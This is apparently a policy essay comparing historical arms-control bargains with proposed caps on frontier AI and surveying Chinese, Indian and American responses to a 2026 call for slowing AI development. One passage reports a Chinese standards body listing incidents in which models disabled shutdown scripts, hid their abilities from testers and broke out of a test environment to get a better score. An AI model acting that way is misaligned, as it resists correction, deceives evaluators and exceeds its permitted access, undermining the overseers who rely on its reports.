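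Many states that could never train a frontier model might accept limits on the spread of such models in exchange for access, as most states did for nuclear technology under the NPT. China is closer to the Soviet Union's position in 1946. The NPT comparison may overstate how willing other states would be to accept limits, because a country could run its economy normally without nuclear weapons, but AI chips are useful to almost every industry.

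Japan agreed to a frozen ratio of 60% in 1922 because it saved money, gained security near home and would otherwise have had to race a richer rival. A frozen gap might look attractive to China if it thought the United States would pull further ahead without a deal, but would be a sacrifice if China expected to catch up. The Japanese case also suggests that a ratio a state finds acceptable can later become a grievance, particularly when the officers who opposed it stay in their jobs.

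Taking part in the drafting seems to help when it lets the state that is behind change the terms. Kato got something he could show to his public. China had no part in the 1963 talks and never accepted the result. But the Soviet Union had a seat in the 1946 talks, and India helped pass the UN resolution that set out principles for the NPT, and neither would accept the result. In Rajya Sabha (1995), an Indian minister quoted Indira Gandhi's complaint that the finished treaty didn't fully meet those principles.

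Governments also became more willing to accept limits once they had the weapons or test results that those limits would have denied them. The Soviet Union rejected a plan to control atomic weapons when it had none, but later helped write the partial test ban and the NPT. China joined the NPT as a recognised nuclear power and signed the full test ban after finishing its tests. A cut-off date can therefore encourage a state to hurry. China's 1964 test came before the NPT's deadline for recognition as a nuclear power, and a laboratory that expected a freeze on AI at existing levels would have a similar reason to train its biggest model before the freeze began.

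### How far the cases apply to AI

Four cases can't establish a general rule, especially when they differed in so many ways. The Soviet Union in 1946 faced an American nuclear monopoly, while Japan in 1921 was already a strong naval power. Stalin might have rejected any inspections, and India had its recent war with China to consider. The public record can also mislead, because the Japanese navy's instructions and Husain's note both set out how to present objections to an audience.

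AI also poses a danger to its owner that these weapons did not, because the owner could lose control of it. Fear of this could give China a reason to accept a cap on AI. Japan had no such reason to accept a cap on battleships in 1922.

Earlier negotiators had an easier job with verification. They could count hulls and measure guns, and other countries could often detect nuclear explosions from a distance, though Japan still hid how powerful its new battleships were. The choice of what to limit also caused trouble. Hattori notes that the powers soon began racing to build the smaller ships whose total tonnage the Washington treaty had left unlimited, and by 1941 Japanese aircraft were sinking the battleships it had limited. Negotiators who limit training compute would face the same problem with better algorithms, which inspectors can't count.

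## How have China and other states that are behind responded?

Chinese officials had been objecting to American chip controls for almost four years when Amodei published an essay in September 2026 calling for a slowdown. He also asked for tighter export controls in the essay, so a Chinese critic might object to the slowdown, the controls, or the fact that Americans had drawn up the plan without China. A government that objects only to the controls might agree to a cap that came without them, but one that objects to slowing down would refuse even a fair cap.

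### China's case against chip controls

In October 2022 China's foreign ministry responded to the first chip controls by accusing the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony. Two months later China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization. The Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement the Chinese government issued in October 2023, turned this objection into a general principle. It opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and the use of technological monopolies and coercive measures to disrupt the supply chain. It also said that AI should always remain under human control.

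China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 is more practical. It covers computing infrastructure, open-source development, help for poorer countries and safety testing, and it gives the United Nations the central role. Neither text proposes limiting how far or how fast AI may advance. So before 2026, China had a settled public position on spread controls but hardly any on frontier caps.

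A Chinese standards committee, TC260, has classed foreign export controls as a safety risk since 2024. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the third in an annual series. The series began as a way to carry out the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Among the risks to computing infrastructure, TC260 lists "certain countries" cutting off chips, software, tools and services. The wording closely follows the Initiative's, except that TC260 names export controls.

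Treating a trade dispute as a safety problem suits Beijing, but a hospital or power company that relied on an AI service could be harmed if a foreign supplier withdrew it. Under TC260's classification, a package that combines a cap with tighter chip controls reduces one risk and increases another.

### Four replies to the September essay

The foreign ministry gave the mildest reply. On 14 September a reporter asked its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, about slowing frontier AI and about the claim that a Chinese lead could pose "grave danger" to the world. Mint reports that he criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" in reply. It isn't clear which subject he meant, but "confrontation" fits the claim about China better than it fits a slowdown.

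The next day, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), Guo said that AI was developing "at an incredible speed" and that safeguards to keep it from getting out of control needed to be strengthened promptly. He also said that no single country or company could find solutions alone, and that the United Nations should play the main role. As the press reported his replies, he did not say on either day that slowing down would be a mistake.

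The commerce ministry was harsher, if the Global Times quoted it correctly. According to the newspaper, as cited by Stan, the ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Chinese officials have made the same charge against chip controls since 2022, and the ministry deals with trade, so it was probably thinking of the controls. It also treated a company's essay as evidence of American policy, although President Trump had dismissed calls for a slowdown the day before.

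China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, accused Amodei, Altman and Musk of a "coordinated play". According to its editorial, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, they wanted to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. The editorial writers thought that Americans were now trying to restrict software because curbs on chips and equipment had failed, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*.

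They also compared the companies' plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The comparison is accurate for Amodei's plan, which would bring China in only after companies in democracies had agreed on standards. In the same editorial they urged the two countries to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", so they were not against talking about safety.

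The Global Times, a more combative state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". According to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*, the newspaper's editorial alleged that Amodei wanted to hold China back with technological barriers, preserve an American monopoly and keep China out of global governance. The editorial also said that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. This could be true if American laboratories kept safety lessons to themselves and Chinese laboratories had to learn them from their own accidents.

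| Speaker | Objects to slowing down? | Objects to the export controls? | Objects to being left out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | No | Not by name | Yes |
| Commerce ministry | Not in the words reported | Probably | Not in the words reported |
| China Daily | Only to the motive | Yes | Yes |
| Global Times | Only to the motive | Yes | Yes |

None of the four argued that frontier AI was safe or that American laboratories should continue at full speed. Dropping the export controls and letting China help write the plan would remove most of what they disliked, but it might not end the suspicion about motive.

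Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, made the clearest complaint about the package. As Stan reports, he said Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead over it. Sinha raised much the same objection in India.

### The claim that slowing down and speeding up are both containment

Two days after the editorials, the Global Times published a broader accusation. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported that Chinese experts saw little difference between Americans who wanted to slow AI and Americans who refused to. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who was among those refusing, said the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. The experts thought both camps wanted to contain China and preserve American hegemony.

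If the experts count both a call to slow down and a refusal to slow down as signs of containment, they would have reached the same conclusion whatever the Americans had proposed. That makes their conclusion a poor guide to how China would treat a different offer. They are right that the two camps share an aim, since Johnson and Amodei both wanted to stay ahead of China. But Amodei's requests on chips and distillation would serve that aim with or without a slowdown, so the shared aim is a reason to object to the controls rather than to slowing down.

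One of the experts, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, did discuss the slowdown itself. He said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everybody else to slow down, and he predicted that "no company will actually slow down". *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that by the end of November, Amodei and Altman both said their companies had slowed internal development, and Altman said this had been a real competitive disadvantage. Ma's prediction now looks too strong, although outsiders can't easily check the companies' claims and Anthropic's announced delay was only six weeks.

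Qi also cites Stanford's finding that the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart in overall performance. Estimates of the lag in months suggest a wider gap. But if Chinese officials believe they have nearly caught up, they will see a freeze in place as a way to stop China just before it draws level.

### Evidence that China worries about the frontier

TC260 released its framework on 14 September, the same day China Daily published its editorial. In the preface, the committee writes that AI is already showing a tendency towards recursive self-improvement, the development that had alarmed Amodei. It adds that the possibility of AI's speed and direction exceeding human control "demands attention and vigilance", in The Straits Times' translation.

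The TC260 committee's language has grown stronger each year. In 2024 it wrote that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, and in 2025 it added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In 2026 it wrote that self-acceleration had begun. It also listed past incidents, including some in which models disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to get a better score. It named no company, but the last kind matches the OpenAI agents' break-in of July.

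TC260 proposes different remedies from Amodei's. It calls promoting innovation the first priority. Its five governing principles include monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but none limits the pace of development. The committee does want research into common rules for catastrophic AI risks, which could at least be a subject for talks.

The framework isn't binding, but regulators can use it as a yardstick for companies, as Wen Yuheng, a law professor, explained on Chinese state television (华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treated the previous version as a statement of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understood the risks, and that seems the right way to read this one too. It is good evidence of what specialists near the government think, but weak evidence of what China would give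 up, because the government gave up almost nothing by publishing it.

Compulsory rules would be stronger evidence, because Chinese companies would have to bear the cost of complying. In May 2026 three Chinese government bodies told developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, interrupt and recover from improper behaviour. Chinese officials are also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, told reporters that it would be the first of its kind. He thinks that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. China relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards and outside testing, and has not proposed embedded evaluators.

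China's leaders have raised the same concern in speeches. The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* reports that Premier Li Qiang warned in June of "serious consequences" if governance failed to keep up with technology. In July President Xi repeated that AI should always remain under human control.

Chinese security officials also worry about frontier AI because Americans own it. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. A cap on American laboratories would ease both this fear and the fear of AI that nobody controls. American chip controls ease neither fear for China, and they leave Chinese defenders with less computing power.

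### Chinese scientists who have backed limits

Some Chinese scientists have supported limits that their government has not. The South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* reported in 2023 that several experts in mainland China and Hong Kong supported the call to pause AI development at the level of GPT-4. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on several "red lines" for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

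The Chinese signatories of the red lines included Andrew Yao, winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu. Yao and Zhang also signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. Like that statement, the red lines are caps based on what an AI can do. They don't mention who is ahead, which probably made them easier for scientists from both countries to sign.

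Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told a commentator from the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, that it was better to "slow down a bit" and lay a foundation for safety than to seek quick success. He also argued that countries with advanced AI had a greater duty to prevent reckless development, which would put the burden first on the United States. China Daily printed the interview as *Superintelligence development* in February, seven months before its editorial on Amodei. It noted that the views were not necessarily its own, but it probably would not have printed them if slowing down were a forbidden subject.

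Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* gives good reason to doubt that such warnings are meant to slow foreign laboratories while Chinese ones catch up, as a suspicious American might think. The scientists have mainly influenced Chinese readers, who see them as among the most authoritative voices on AI, and it would be odd for a campaign aimed at foreigners to mostly alarm people in China.

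Mint reports that senior people in China's AI industry have generally not called for a slowdown as a safety measure, whereas the heads of several American laboratories have. Chinese companies are short of chips and their main ambition is to catch up, which a shared limit on the pace of development would prevent.

### The Hong Kong forum

The most direct Chinese objections to slowing down AI came in early December 2026 at an AI governance forum in Hong Kong, a few days after Amodei and Altman published new essays on pacing. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua, and the National University of Singapore organised the forum, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

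Kanchwala, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Gao Wen told the forum that "development is paramount". Gao directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy. He argued that regulators shouldn't hold back progress over any single worry, and should restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals.

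Gong Ke, who heads an institute on China's AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules haven't stopped innovation, and called for compulsory reporting of incidents. The comparison is fair for accidents that investigators can study afterwards, but it works less well for the danger that worries Amodei, because there might not be much time to investigate once a botnet had taken over the internet.

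Gao and Gong's main arguments don't depend on export controls or on who drafts the rules, so they would also count against an even-handed cap. If the Chinese government shares them, removing the chip controls from Amodei's package wouldn't be enough to win its consent. But both men spoke as experts, and Gao's objection was to slowing China's own industry. No one in either account of the forum objects to the United States slowing down by itself.

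Gao's exception also leaves some room for agreement. A restriction on systems that can rewrite their goals resembles the red line on self-improvement and overlaps with Amodei's proposed speed limit. But Amodei would delay the use of any new model to build its successor, while Gao would act only against systems that were dangerous in themselves.

The moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, said that acting only against dangerous systems is difficult because developers may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits. Scher and colleagues want a low ceiling on all training for the same reason. Xue, who had also signed the 2024 red lines, instead preferred continuous attention to how models behave over slowing their development, even though he said that recursive self-improvement had already begun.

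### States further behind

In July 2025 Premier Li made a proposal aimed at countries with no frontier laboratory, a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. TC260 now calls the organisation an authoritative and open platform for building global rules. TC260's previous framework had called for rules through the UN, APEC, the G20 and BRICS, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

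China offers these countries access to AI and a say in decisions about it, both of which the American Diffusion Rule would have rationed. It has commercial and political reasons for this. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng urges Beijing to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. Di is one scholar and doesn't speak for the government, but his essay shows how an offer to share AI can also be a plan to win customers and allies.

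To most of the world, China is itself a leader. A smaller state could ask the same questions about Chinese offers that China asks about American ones, beginning with what the proposer would give up. Published weights are a better offer by this standard than subsidised services on Chinese servers, because Beijing could cut off the services.

In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and India, issued a statement on AI. They wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance and fair access for developing countries, and said much less about limiting frontier AI. India showed similar priorities when it hosted an international AI summit in February 2026, where it assigned one working group to democratising AI resources and another to safe and trusted AI.

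Some Indian opinion welcomes a slowdown. *Let AI safety catch up*, an Indian Express editorial on Amodei's September essay, calls the proposal a "precious window" for better regulation. It argues for compulsory independent evaluators and for cooperation between countries against the most dangerous uses of AI. It also argues that the companies' sincerity hardly matters because the risk is real either way. The newspaper doesn't speak for the Indian government, but it is easy to see why the idea appeals in a country that has no frontier training runs to stop.

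The United States, meanwhile, has been resisting AI governance in forums where these countries would have a say. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the US has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

### What Washington has offered China

Trump and Xi agreed at their September summit to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

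Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to tell each other about. He thought an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country would probably qualify. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong similarly wanted the two sides to agree on what counts as an AI accident.

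The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. Biden and Xi had made a similar but narrower promise in 2024, about the decision to use nuclear weapons.

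It isn't clear whether the dialogue convened in November. Kanchwala reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, and that the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was uncertain in early December. The agreement on military decisions is useful, but it limits only how armies use AI and doesn't restrict what either country builds. The new American rule on remote access to chips, by contrast, took effect on the day the two presidents met.

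None of these American accounts mentions an offer to cap frontier AI, with or without export controls. Officials' other remarks make a private offer seem unlikely. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". After Shenzhen, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations suggested that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship can bear, partly because China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

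The Chinese government has been responding to a chief executive who can't bind the United States or lift an export control. Its public answers don't show how it would respond to a government that could. Officials who privately wanted a cap would have good reason to attack the chip controls first, hoping to get a cap without them, but officials who wanted no cap could also attack the controls, since that is easier to defend than a wish to keep racing. If Washington offered a cap without the controls, the officials who wanted no cap would have to find another objection, but Washington has not publicly made that offer.
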